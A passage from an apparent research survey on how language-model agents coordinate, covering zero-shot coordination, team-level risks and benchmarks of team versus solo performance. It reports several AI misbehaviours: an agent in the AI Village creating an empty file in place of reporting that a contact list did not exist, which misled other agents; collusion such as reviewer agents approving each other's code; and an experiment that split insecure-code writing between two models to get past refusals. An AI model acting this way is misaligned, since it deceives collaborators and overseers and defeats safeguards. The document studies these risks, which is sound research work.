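Language-model agents can receive such a principle as an instruction. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, first tried the cat-and-dog game without one. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning gave cat as the natural meaning of "light on", while GPT-5.2's gave dog. The researchers then added a short instruction, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, to avoid any action that relies on a signal or a division of roles that could just as well be reversed. This is close to the test that other-play applies by shuffling labels. With this instruction, the agents consistently removed the barrier and took the certain 5.

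The text reduced failures in six of nine small games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It also made agents too cautious, so they kept choosing the safe option in games where partners could form a convention as they played. Off-belief learning has the same weakness.

More capable models may need less help. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to write a program that would play well with partners written independently. Each model revised its program many times but could test it only with copies of that program. The programs played in six kitchens from Overcooked V2, a harder version of the cooking game. When paired, programs from separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 130 to 218 points, depending on the kitchen. No earlier method in the comparison averaged more than 112 in any kitchen, and other-play never exceeded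 62. The programs also formed conventions during the game in the two kitchens that require it. Programs from different model families worked together too.

This is the best evidence so far that strangers can make compatible choices without a special training method. Using programs also makes forecasting easier, because an engineer can read and run them before the team meets. However, the models had explicit instructions to prepare for unknown partners, which an agent repairing a bug may not have. Progress has also been uneven. In the cat-and-dog game, where models choose each action directly, Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

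### Partners that do not share the principle

The guarantees of other-play and off-belief learning cover only teams whose members all follow the same principle. Hu and colleagues said in 2020 that their agents need to coordinate only with others built for zero-shot coordination. The makers of Copilot, Codex and Claude have no obligation to adopt the same principle or to keep it in their next releases.

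Population training does not rely on this assumption. The developer builds a varied pool of partners and trains one agent to do as well as possible with all of them. The best-known version is fictitious co-play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) describe in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents for Overcooked in self-play, each from a different random start. They saved each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training, which gave 96 partners. The different random starts produced different conventions, and saving agents at different stages produced different levels of skill. The main agent then trained with partners drawn from this pool. The partners no longer learned, so only the main agent adapted.

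Variety in the training partners' skill mattered a great deal. When Strouse and colleagues left partly trained and untrained partners out of the training pool, the agent and a partner that imitated human play delivered 4.7 soups per game, down from 10.6. With a partner that acted at random, deliveries fell from 8.6 to 1.0. Adding partners with different network designs to the full pool brought no further gain.

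The lever game shows what population training gives up. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained with a pool of self-play agents would choose at random among the nine better levers, because its partners are spread over them. The expected scores for each pairing of separately trained agents follow from this:

| | Self-play | Other-play | Population training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
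| **Other-play** | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Population training** | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

An other-play agent scores very well with partners trained the same way and gets nothing with anyone else. The population-trained agent does poorly with everyone, though slightly better than the other-play agent when paired with self-play partners. Its advantage becomes substantial only when it has time to adapt. If it played ten rounds with the same self-play partner and each saw the other's choices, it could copy the partner's lever from the second round on and would expect about 9.1 points in total, while an agent that always chose the tenth lever would get nothing.

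Supporters of population training can therefore reply that most real tasks last long enough for an agent to adapt, and that a good pool of training partners prepares it to do so. But Chirra and colleagues note that it is still unclear how to build a pool that represents the partners an agent is likely to meet. Much of the later work tries to make the pool more varied or use it better.

### State blocking

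Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, argue that different random starts produce too little variety, since the resulting agents often solve a task in similar ways. They force partners to find other solutions by making some states of the game costly. A state here is a complete description of the game at one moment, including where the agents stand and what they carry. In its simplest form, the partner's reward becomes

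new reward = usual reward − α, whenever the next state is a blocked one

where α is the size of the penalty. The version that Kang and colleagues used is smoother, with a penalty that grows as the partner gets closer to the blocked state. A partner that has to avoid one corridor, for example, learns to carry its onions along another. One partner policy covers every case, because it receives the blocked state as an input and changes its route accordingly.

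The main agent trains on the original task with the usual reward. Half of its partners are copies of itself and half are these rerouted partners, and it doesn't know which state is blocked. Some blocks would make a partner useless, such as one that stops it picking up plates. The method therefore estimates the fall in expected score from blocking each state, and selects a state to block with probability proportional to exp(−β × fall). Early in training, β is 0 and every state is equally likely to be blocked. β then rises to 1, which makes the most damaging blocks rarer.

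In one test, four agents start at the centre of a 5 × 5 grid and must each reach a different goal. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign the goals to the agents, so agents from separate runs can easily head for the same one. The table compares cross-play scores on this task and in four Overcooked kitchens.

| Task | State blocking | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents, four goals | 957 | 236 (fictitious co-play) |
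| Coordination Ring | 316 | 175 (training in varied kitchens) |
| Cramped Room | 256 | 227 (fictitious co-play) |
| Counter Circuit | 168 | 107 (fictitious co-play) |
| Forced Coordination | 160 | 140 (fictitious co-play) |

The average score of 957 is especially useful for prediction because it is close to the 990 that self-play agents reached with their own copies, so few pairings can have failed badly. In Counter Circuit, the choice of partner still mattered: state-blocking agents scored 246 with copies of themselves but 168 with agents from other runs. Removing the rerouted partners from training cut the cross-play score in that kitchen from 168 to 38, which suggests that they account for most of the gain.

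Kang and colleagues also paired their agents with partners from other training methods and again got the highest average. However, they chose the penalty and the number of blocked states for each task by comparing results on that task. A developer who can't foresee where an agent will work couldn't tune it this way, and might see smaller gains.

### Choosing a specialist for each partner

In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) change what the agent learns from the pool of partners, whereas state blocking changes the pool itself. They argue that a single agent trained with many partners tends to become a generalist that plays passably with all of them without adapting to any. Their method instead trains several specialists and switches between them during the game.

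It begins by grouping partners that work well together. For two training pairs, A and B, it calculates

similarity = (score of A's first player with B's second + score of B's first player with A's second) / (A's self-play score + B's self-play score)

In the invented table of repair agents, A and B each scored 90 in self-play and 70 together, so their similarity is 140/180 = 0.78. B and C scored 40 together, so their similarity is 80/180 = 0.44. A clustering algorithm uses these similarities to divide the pool into groups, and the researchers train one specialist for each group. *ConventionPlay* (2026) similarly uses a table of cross-play scores to find which conventions exist in a pool.

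During the game, the agent uses small neural networks to judge which group its new partner resembles. These networks predict the partner's next goal, such as fetching an onion or delivering a soup. One network has learned from the whole pool, and each of the others from a single group. The agent finds the group network whose predictions have been closest to those of the general network, and hands control to that group's specialist. It repeats the comparison at every step, so it can switch specialists during the game. The paper's title refers to theory of mind, the psychological term for the ability to infer what others intend.

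With ten training partners, this agent matched or beat a single generalist in six of seven Overcooked kitchens, and in all seven when the players could see only part of the kitchen. Ni and colleagues also varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners in the Counter Circuit kitchen. Both agents improved as the pool grew, but the one with specialists improved more, so a larger pool helps more when an agent can tell its partners apart. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report similar benefits from estimating where an unseen partner is and how it tends to behave.

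The groups have the same weakness as the types in type-based forecasting, because a partner that fits none of them still gets whichever specialist seems closest. The test partners in Ni and colleagues' experiments were new to the agent, but they were produced by the same training procedure as the pool, with different random rewards. A coding agent from another company could differ from the pool in many more ways.

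Both 2026 methods also train agents to raise a single shared team score. If that score counts repaired bugs but ignores the deletion of a colleague's work, better coordination will not prevent the deletion and may even speed it up.

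## The views that whole teams must be tested or their powers limited

Modelling a teammate and training an agent to work with strangers both start from the single agent. Some researchers think this misses an important class of failure, because a team of well-behaved agents can still do harm that only a test of the whole team would reveal. Others doubt that anyone can assemble the right team to test in advance when strangers' agents may join at any time, so they would limit what any team can do.

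### Why safe members may not make a safe team

Suppose a company lets each of ten agents spend up to $100 without approval. It tests them one at a time on a project that lacks a $100 software licence, and each agent buys one licence. The company then puts all ten on the same project, and each agent buys the licence again. The team has spent $1,000 on ten licences when it needed only one, even though every agent stayed within its limit.

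The individual tests supported one conclusion about the team, that ten agents would spend at most $1,000 if each spent at most $100. But the company also wanted to avoid paying twice for the same thing, and a test with only one buyer can't show whether agents will duplicate each other's purchases.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, claims that failures "do not decompose across individual agents". Some failures need at least two agents, and others begin as one agent's mistake, which grows as it passes from agent to agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly warns that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into unwanted results.

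In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that capable agents can faithfully serve their owners, have almost identical aims and still produce a disaster together. This claim is about what is possible, so an engineer can't use it to estimate how often such disasters will happen.

In a 2024 experiment that they describe, Jones and colleagues measured the gap between individual models and a team by asking language models to write code with security flaws. Single models succeeded less than 3% of the time, since the more capable ones tended to refuse and the more willing ones lacked the skill. When the researchers divided the work between Claude 3 Opus and a Llama 2 model with its safeguards disabled, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. People planned this division of labour, so the experiment doesn't show how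 often agents would arrive at it themselves. But it does show that a pair of models can often succeed at a task even when each almost always fails it in separate tests.

The AI Village provides an unplanned case. Four of its agents spent four days searching for a list of 93 contacts that o3 had imagined, although people repeatedly told them that the list did not exist. Reid and colleagues trace the lasting belief to an empty file. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created a file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. The Village's agents came from different developers, but this was not enough to stop the error from spreading.

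A second agent may also be a weaker check than it seems. Reid and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement between two agents is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

Tests of single agents are still useful. Barrak studied teams with a planner, an executor and a critic, and found that a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest single predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A test of the planner alone would have predicted many of those failures. Reid and colleagues therefore treat team tests as an addition to tests of the members.

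### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Someone testing a whole team needs to know which failures to look for. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents share the same aims and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | The agents' aims | Do people want them to cooperate? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Two agents rewrite the same file in incompatible ways |
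| Conflict | Partly different | Yes | One assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town |
| Collusion | Usually different, sometimes the same | No | Sellers' agents keep prices high together |

They illustrate miscoordination with an experiment on simulated driving. One GPT-3.5 model had learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

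Conflict here covers any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another, so it can occur even when no agent is hostile. The user with a table at every restaurant will eat at only one, so cancelling the other reservations would help other diners without making that user worse off.

Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. If a company has Copilot review Claude's code, it wants Copilot to look for faults. An agreement between the two agents to approve each other's changes would be collusion, even though both work for the same company. Researchers have observed conflict and collusion in experiments with language models.

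The three failures may also change differently as models improve. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common, because better models are better at communicating and reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, since more capable agents can pursue incompatible aims, or an unwanted agreement, more effectively. The strong results of recent coding models with unfamiliar partners fit the expectation about miscoordination, but they provide little evidence about conflict or collusion because those partners shared a goal.

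### Testing a team that does not exist yet

An ad hoc team can't be tested as a whole before its members meet. Ten agent products can form 120 different teams of three, before counting different versions and instructions. A company also may not notice that its team has grown. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers may end up dealing with a customer's agent, which the company has never tested and does not control.

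The makers of AI agents could test their products together before release, but Hammond and colleagues expect worries about trade secrets to make this difficult. They suggest that governments could help arrange joint tests, for example through national AI safety institutes.

Those who favour whole-team tests reply that many teams are easier to anticipate than this suggests. The company in the opening case knows it has installed Copilot, Codex and Claude, and can run all three in a copy of its repository. Reid and colleagues, who consulted industry representatives in 2026, found that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose. The agents mostly interacted through shared documents, calendars and code, so a tester can at least identify where interactions are likely.

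The tester can then stage the most likely line-ups, starting with a few agents that have limited powers and adding agents and powers in steps. Two buyers would have been enough to reveal the duplicate licences. Deliberate faults, such as late replies or garbled messages, can partly stand in for an unfamiliar member. A short test with two agents would still miss a failure that needs eight agents or a week of interaction, and Reid and colleagues note that such failures often take time to appear.

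### Limits that need no forecast

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats leaving harbour when a radio message tells them to turn back because of whales. Ninety obey, while the other ten carry on and return with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time. They expect AI agents to face similar choices, with no harbourmaster, fines or reputations to restrain them.

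Bariach and Law use "unruly swarms" to mean populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that remains unpredictable even if each agent is aligned, meaning made to act on human values. A group of aligned agents might not itself be aligned, and in practice some agents will follow other values or none. Bariach and Law therefore want developers and governments to take the conditions in which agents meet as seriously as the design of each agent. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, likewise calls the question of whether one model behaves well "the wrong size" for a world in which agents from different owners deal with one another. He wants different institutions to hold different powers over these agents, as they do in markets.

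The company with the ten buyers can apply this idea to its own budget. It puts $300 in a shared account and lets agents buy things only from there. If n agents join the project and each may spend $100, the most that the team can spend is

the smaller of $100 × n and $300

With the individual allowance alone, the ceiling is $100 × n, which is unknown when nobody knows how many agents will join. The shared account sets the ceiling at $300 for any number of agents with any policies. This ceiling doesn't depend on a list of possible teammates, whereas the worst-case floor that Villin and colleagues calculate holds only for teammates on a list.

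It does depend on how the account works:

- Every payment has to go through the account. If one agent also has a company credit card, the ceiling fails.
- The account has to check the balance and deduct the price in a single step. Otherwise, when $100 is left, two agents could both see enough money and both spend it.
- The limit has to cover a stated period. A limit of $300 a month allows $3,600 a year.

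An engineer can check these conditions by inspecting one payment system, which is much easier than predicting ten agents.

The cap limits the damage but doesn't make the team work better. The first three agents may still buy the same licence, leaving a fourth with no money for something the project needs. A shared record of purchases could prevent this if the agents consult it and its entries are true. The empty file in the AI Village was a false entry of this kind. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared item with its creator and the evidence behind it, so that other agents can tell a verified file from an invented one.

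Permissions limit which actions an agent can take, rather than how much it can do. A company might forbid one agent to delete files but allow another to do so. The first agent can then ask the second to delete a file, and the second may assume that someone has approved the request. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Because of it, permissions that are safe for each agent alone can be unsafe for the team. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing an agent's authority each time it passes on a task, and checking that authority again just before any sensitive action.

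Rules of exchange govern what agents send to one another. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form instead, the booking agent would see that the departure airport and cabin class were blank and ask for them. The rule works without anyone predicting which wrong assumption the booking agent might make.

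Human approval is a familiar limit too, but it weakens as teams grow. Reid and colleagues describe how people who face constant requests start to approve them by reflex. They suggest capping each reviewer's workload and slowing the agents down when requests exceed the cap. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, would outlaw large swarms because he thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. He cites no measurement for this opinion, but the number of possible pairs does grow quickly, from 45 among ten agents to 499,500 among 1,000.

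The greatest weakness of limits is that people have to think of them. Ten agents could stay under the $300 cap while each starting a free trial that later turns into a paid contract, or each sending a supplier the same confidential plan, because neither action would cost anything on the day. The company therefore still has to predict some of the team's behaviour when it decides what to limit.

Limits on results can cover more cases than limits on particular actions. Hammond and colleagues point to circuit breakers in financial markets, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. These work whatever caused the movement, although someone first had to decide to monitor prices.

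Someone also needs the authority to impose a limit. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations agree on shared rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. A company can cap its own account in any of these settings, but on the open internet it has no power over the agents that correspond to the ten boats.

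### A thousand agents on one theorem

Anthropic has tried letting a very large team of agents organise itself within a fixed setting. The task was to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic had already published the first complete proof of this kind in September 2026. Dozens of agents had written it in 11 days, directed by a researcher and using a platform, Prove2Me, that tracked which parts remained to be proved. Early attempts without the platform had failed because the agents lost track of the project.

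Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe a second run in which 1,000 agents worked without the platform or the researcher's direction. The agents received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with 47 results from the earlier proof and a one-sentence sketch of the route. One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The lead had instructions to divide up the work, but the agents had no other guidance on how to organise themselves. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The team had no internet access, and automated systems monitored it.

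The agents finished in 28.7 hours. They produced a third as much text as the September team, and their proof was one-seventh as long.

Any proof that passed the check was sure to be correct whatever the agents did, so nobody needed to predict which agent would prove which statement or how the lead would divide the work. However, the team could fail to finish.

The setting also had to prevent a failure much like the one in the spending example. In earlier trials on a single shared machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Martin and colleagues solved this by giving each agent its own small virtual machine, so that one agent could no longer use up the resources the others needed.

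The 1,000 agents all ran the same model for one owner and had a lead from the start, so the run is weak evidence of how Copilot, Codex and Claude would organise themselves. Few workplaces have a check as strict as Lean's. In the company's repository, for example, a change can pass every test and still delete a colleague's unfinished work.

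## Do members' solo results predict the team's results?

If agents' results in their makers' solo tests largely determined how a team performs, the engineer with Copilot, Codex and Claude could forecast the team's performance from existing scores and would need few new tests. Otherwise, the engineer would have to watch the agents work together.

Suppose a job has two halves. Working alone, Claude completes one half in 80% of attempts and Codex completes the other half in 80%. If their failures are unrelated and working together neither helps nor hinders them, the pair should finish the job 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. A success rate well below 64% would point to an interaction effect, meaning team behaviour that doesn't appear when the members work alone.

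Most researchers compare a team with a solo baseline, which is how well one agent does the whole job alone when given all the information. This comparison separates the difficulty of the job from the difficulty of doing it with other agents.

### Two halves of a maze

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 language models on small mazes, drawn as text on a 6 × 6 grid. The average route took seven to nine steps. Each model faced the mazes in three ways:

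1. One agent saw the complete map.
2. One agent saw two versions of the map, each with about half the cells hidden. Together they showed everything.
3. Two agents running the same model saw one half-hidden map each, and had up to 50 turns of conversation to find the route. Both had to agree to a move before making it.

The second and third tests contain the same information, so a difference between them comes from having to share it. The researchers scored each attempt as

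score = (a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go after the last valid move. A score of 1 means the agents reached the goal, and 0 means they got no closer to it.

About half the models were nearly perfect when given the complete map. Giving a single agent the map in two parts significantly lowered the scores of about a third of the models, but dividing the parts between two agents lowered the scores of almost all of them. Distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model, did especially badly in pairs.

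In one failed conversation between two Grok 3 agents, the first agent gave positions as row and column without saying so, and the second read them as column and row. The second agent therefore took (1,2) to mean column 1, row 2 instead of row 1, column 2. The mismatch was easy to miss because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order. A solo test would not reveal this problem, because an agent working alone only has to understand its own notation.

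Better collaborators settled such matters at once. OpenAI's o3 began by defining a coordinate system, stating where it thought the start was and asking what was in the cells it couldn't see. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained the map's symbols but proposed no way to refer to positions.

Davidson and colleagues also paired different models and found that the pair's score depended on which one spoke first. When o3 opened the conversation with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 on average. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, the same pair scored 0.62, partly because o3 tended to copy its partner's looser style. The two agents' solo scores were the same in both cases, so a forecast based only on those scores could not predict this difference.

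A mixed pair sometimes did worse than its weaker member did with a copy of itself. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini scored lower together than either did with its own copy. Mixed pairs seldom beat the stronger model's score with its own copy, so that score was a more reliable guide.

Teams recovered much of the loss when o3 wrote only the opening message and the weaker model then took its place. At that point o3 had seen only half the map, so it could not have given away the route. The improvement came from the clear terms it set. Bringing o3 in after two weak models had started talking helped less, and the benefit shrank the longer they had talked.

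Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study, and its maze task has little practical use for most companies. Later tests use more recent models and ordinary office work.

### Two features in one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents a task much like the one in the company's repository. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same version of a program, working on its own machine but free to message its partner at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran tests for both features. The benchmark has 652 such tasks from 12 open-source libraries. The features were compatible in principle, but the researchers' own separate solutions conflicted in 77% of tasks, so the agents usually had to coordinate.

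For the solo baseline, one agent wrote both features. The table shows how often each arrangement succeeded.

| Model | One agent writes both features | Two agents write one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

The solo scores rank the five models in the same order as their scores in pairs, so they carry some information about teams. But they are a poor guide to how much a model's score drops when it works in a pair. MiniMax-M2 was 14 points ahead of Qwen3-Coder alone but only one point ahead in pairs.

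A later version of the study comes closer to testing the forecast made by multiplying the members' solo success rates. Khatua and colleagues looked at the tasks where each agent could write its own feature alone. The forecast for these pairs would be near 100% success, but even the best models failed about half the time. Pairs of human programmers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten, so dividing the work does not by itself explain the agents' failures.

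The agents used up to a fifth of their actions to communicate, which reduced the number of clashing edits but did not significantly raise any model's success rate. They often agreed on which lines each would change without discussing what the code on those lines should do, so their code could fail to work together even when their edits didn't clash.

The researchers read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 42%, one agent clearly announced its plan and the other ignored it. In another 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in the other 26% communication broke down, for instance when a direct question got no answer. A solo test might show that an agent breaks its promises, but not that it ignores a partner's plan.

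Larger teams did worse in a small experiment with 46 tasks, where success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The multiplication forecast predicts some decline, because more parts have to go right. If two agents succeed 68.6% of the time, each part succeeds with probability √0.686 ≈ 0.83, which gives 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual results were well below this, so the agents seem to have interfered with each other more as teams grew. The decline was smaller in *CoCoBench* (2026), where agents plan physical tasks together and average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four.

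### Agents that serve different users

Agents in the maze and coding studies shared a goal, but agents that serve different people may not. Paliskara and colleagues point to a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add food to one group order.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulates four settings in which users compete for something they share: a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and a group order or booking. It compares teams, in which every user has a separate agent, to a single agent that receives all the users' requests. This single agent, called the coordinator, is the solo baseline here. The study covers 77 scenarios and up to five models. Unless stated otherwise, the teams' agents could message one another.

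The gap between the coordinator and the team was largest in the computing budget task, where 4 to 16 researchers each asked for a set of overnight jobs and the budget could not cover them all. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value and the team achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

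The gap was smaller for the merge queue, at 92% for the Opus 5 coordinator and 81% for its team. For group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a user's special request, such as having only a side dish, about twice as often as the team did.

The clinic gives the clearest evidence on solo scores, because Paliskara and colleagues ran it with all five models and in two versions. The clinic was fully booked, so to fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move a routine appointment and rebook the displaced patient. The facts about how urgent a case was arrived in a single call in one version and over two to five calls in the other. The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

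| Model | Facts together: coordinator | Facts together: team | Facts scattered: coordinator | Facts scattered: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

When the facts were scattered, GPT-5.6 Sol was the best coordinator by eight points but its team came third, so the solo scores did not predict which model would make the best team. Scattering the facts lowered the Sol coordinator's score by about 4 points and the Sol team's by about 36. The coordinator's results alone would have given little warning of the team's drop.

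Teams sometimes failed even when one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. This was true for 80% of the urgent patients whom Opus 5 teams failed in the scattered version. The agents often offered a later appointment instead of moving a routine one. Opus 5 teams did better in the clinic when the agents could not message each other but could still read shared patient notes. In the computing budget task, which had no shared notes, teams without messages achieved almost nothing.

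The researchers found effective fixes, but a fix that worked in one setting could fail in another:

- **Computing budget:** An extra agent acted as team lead. Leads with instructions to rank jobs by value raised the team's score above the coordinator's for groups of four and eight users.
- **Clinic:** Three added instructions, including one to book urgent patients for the same day, raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator, without these instructions, had scored 84.3%.
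- **Group orders:** Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 attempts, 47.4% succeeded with a lead and 45.5% with no change at all. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1%.

The last result occurred because, in a third to a half of cases, the agent that placed the order did so before reading the user's request, although the request had almost always gone to that agent. A lead could make the same mistake.

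These comparisons may overstate what a company could gain by using one agent, since rival firms would not let a single agent see all their requests. For these firms, the coordinator is useful for measuring how much the team loses, but it isn't a practical alternative. Paliskara and colleagues are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark, MAMUBench, so that others can measure the loss for new models. Running it once with an Opus 5 team uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the small units of text that language models process, so few researchers can afford to run it often.

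### A formula for team scores

Even if solo scores are not enough, they might be one input to a useful formula. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to find one. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure on six benchmarks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. Every combination had comparable tools, instructions and computing power. The structures were a single agent and four kinds of team:

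- **Independent:** the agents work without contact, and the system combines their results.
- **Centralised:** a lead agent hands out the work and checks it.
- **Decentralised:** the agents talk to one another as equals.
- **Hybrid:** a lead directs the work, but the other agents can also talk among themselves.

Teams ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent, for a centralised team on financial analysis, to 70.0% worse, for an independent team on a planning task. These are relative changes, so a rise from 30% to 54% would count as 80% better. Financial analysis divides easily into separate questions, whereas each step in the planning task depends on the one before. Every kind of team did worse than one agent on the planning task. The Decoder reported almost the same range from an earlier version of the study, which had 180 experiments.

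Team structure also affected how mistakes spread. By the researchers' measure, independent teams multiplied errors by 17.2, because nobody checked an agent's work before it entered the result. Centralised teams, where a lead agent did this checking, multiplied them by 4.4. An ad hoc team may have no lead.

The formula's fit is measured by R², which compares its errors with those of a forecaster who always predicts the average score:

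R² = 1 − (sum of the formula's squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from always predicting the average)

Kim and colleagues' formula had an R² of 0.373 in cross-validation, where they tested it on results they hadn't used to fit it. R² runs from 0 for a formula that does no better than predicting the average to 1 for a perfect one. The formula's squared errors were therefore 63% as large as those from predicting the average, and its typical error, found by taking the square root, was 79% as large. If scores typically differ from the average by 20 points, the formula's predictions would typically be off by about 16 points.

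This improvement is modest, and some of the formula's inputs, such as the number of messages and the spread of errors, come from watching the team at work. An engineer who has only the members' solo scores would have less information to predict from.

The formula was much better at choosing a structure than at predicting scores. It picked the best of five structures for 87% of the combinations left out of the fitting, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Forecasts can rank the structures correctly and still get every score wrong if a task is unusually hard for all of them. Suppose the formula predicts 50% for a centralised team, 40% for a decentralised team and 30% for a single agent, but they actually score 25%, 18% and 10%. Every forecast is at least 20 points too high, though the centralised team is still the best choice.

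Choosing a structure helps a company that designs its own team, but it helps less when the agents come from different owners and nobody can appoint a lead.

Other comparisons find that a single agent is hard to beat. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Lin (2026) tested six multi-agent systems on ten benchmarks, all with GPT-4.1. Five scored between 2.6 and 11.3 points below the single agent, and the sixth scored too close to it to tell which was better.

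Teams do best when the work splits into parts that hardly affect one another. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the research, reports that the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as much text. About half of the flaws the group found were in code the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, they used about the same amount of text per flaw. Adding up solo results would have given a fair forecast there, because one agent's search rarely interferes with another's.

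Even an accurate forecast of a team's score would leave out how the team achieved it. In one study of simulated companies, Anthropic found that teams' solutions were more effective than a single agent's but less ethical.

### Whether stronger models will close the gap

A better model would probably avoid many of these failures. A careful agent explains its coordinates, reads its messages before ordering and keeps its promises. If progress removes such mistakes, the gap between solo and team results may be temporary, and solo scores will become better predictors.

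Some evidence suggests that members' solo results predict the team's results. In the mazes, larger models and those that reason at length before answering tended to collaborate better. In *CoCoBench*, the strongest models' scores stayed fairly steady as teams grew, while those of a small open model, InternVL3.5-8B, fell from 16.9% with two agents to 7.7% with four. Chirra and colleagues found that only the most capable models wrote programs that cooperated unusually well with strangers' programs. Weaker models' programs scored lower both with copies of themselves and with strangers' programs.

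Stronger models can score higher in a team and still lose as much or more by working in one, because their solo scores are higher too. In the clinic with scattered facts, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.6 Terra both as a coordinator and in a team, but it lost 36 points by working in a team while Terra lost 25. Opus 5 beat Sonnet 5 in both roles, and each lost about 15 points. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent solved more than 45% of a benchmark's tasks. A team has little room to improve on a strong solo agent, and its members still have to coordinate.

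There is little evidence of how results have changed across model generations, because each study used different tasks. A drop in a maze in 2025 and a drop in a clinic in 2026 don't establish a trend. For a partial comparison, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, retested 47 CooperBench tasks, using the same model for every arrangement. The single agent solved 26, and ordinary pairs still did worse. Pairs using Relic, a system that turns past failures into rules for the team, solved 28. The two extra tasks could easily be luck, but these pairs at least did no worse than the single agent. Du and colleagues also found that 183 of the 652 CooperBench tasks were broken, so the original success rates call for some caution.

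Relic is also relevant to teams whose members change. Its software can require a review before anyone merges a change to code that other parts of the program depend on, and the requirement stays in force when a new agent takes over as reviewer. In one experiment, Du and colleagues tested new agents with and without the rules that an earlier team had learned. The new agents' code behaved correctly in 25.4% of checks without the rules, 34.6% when the agents could read them, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them.

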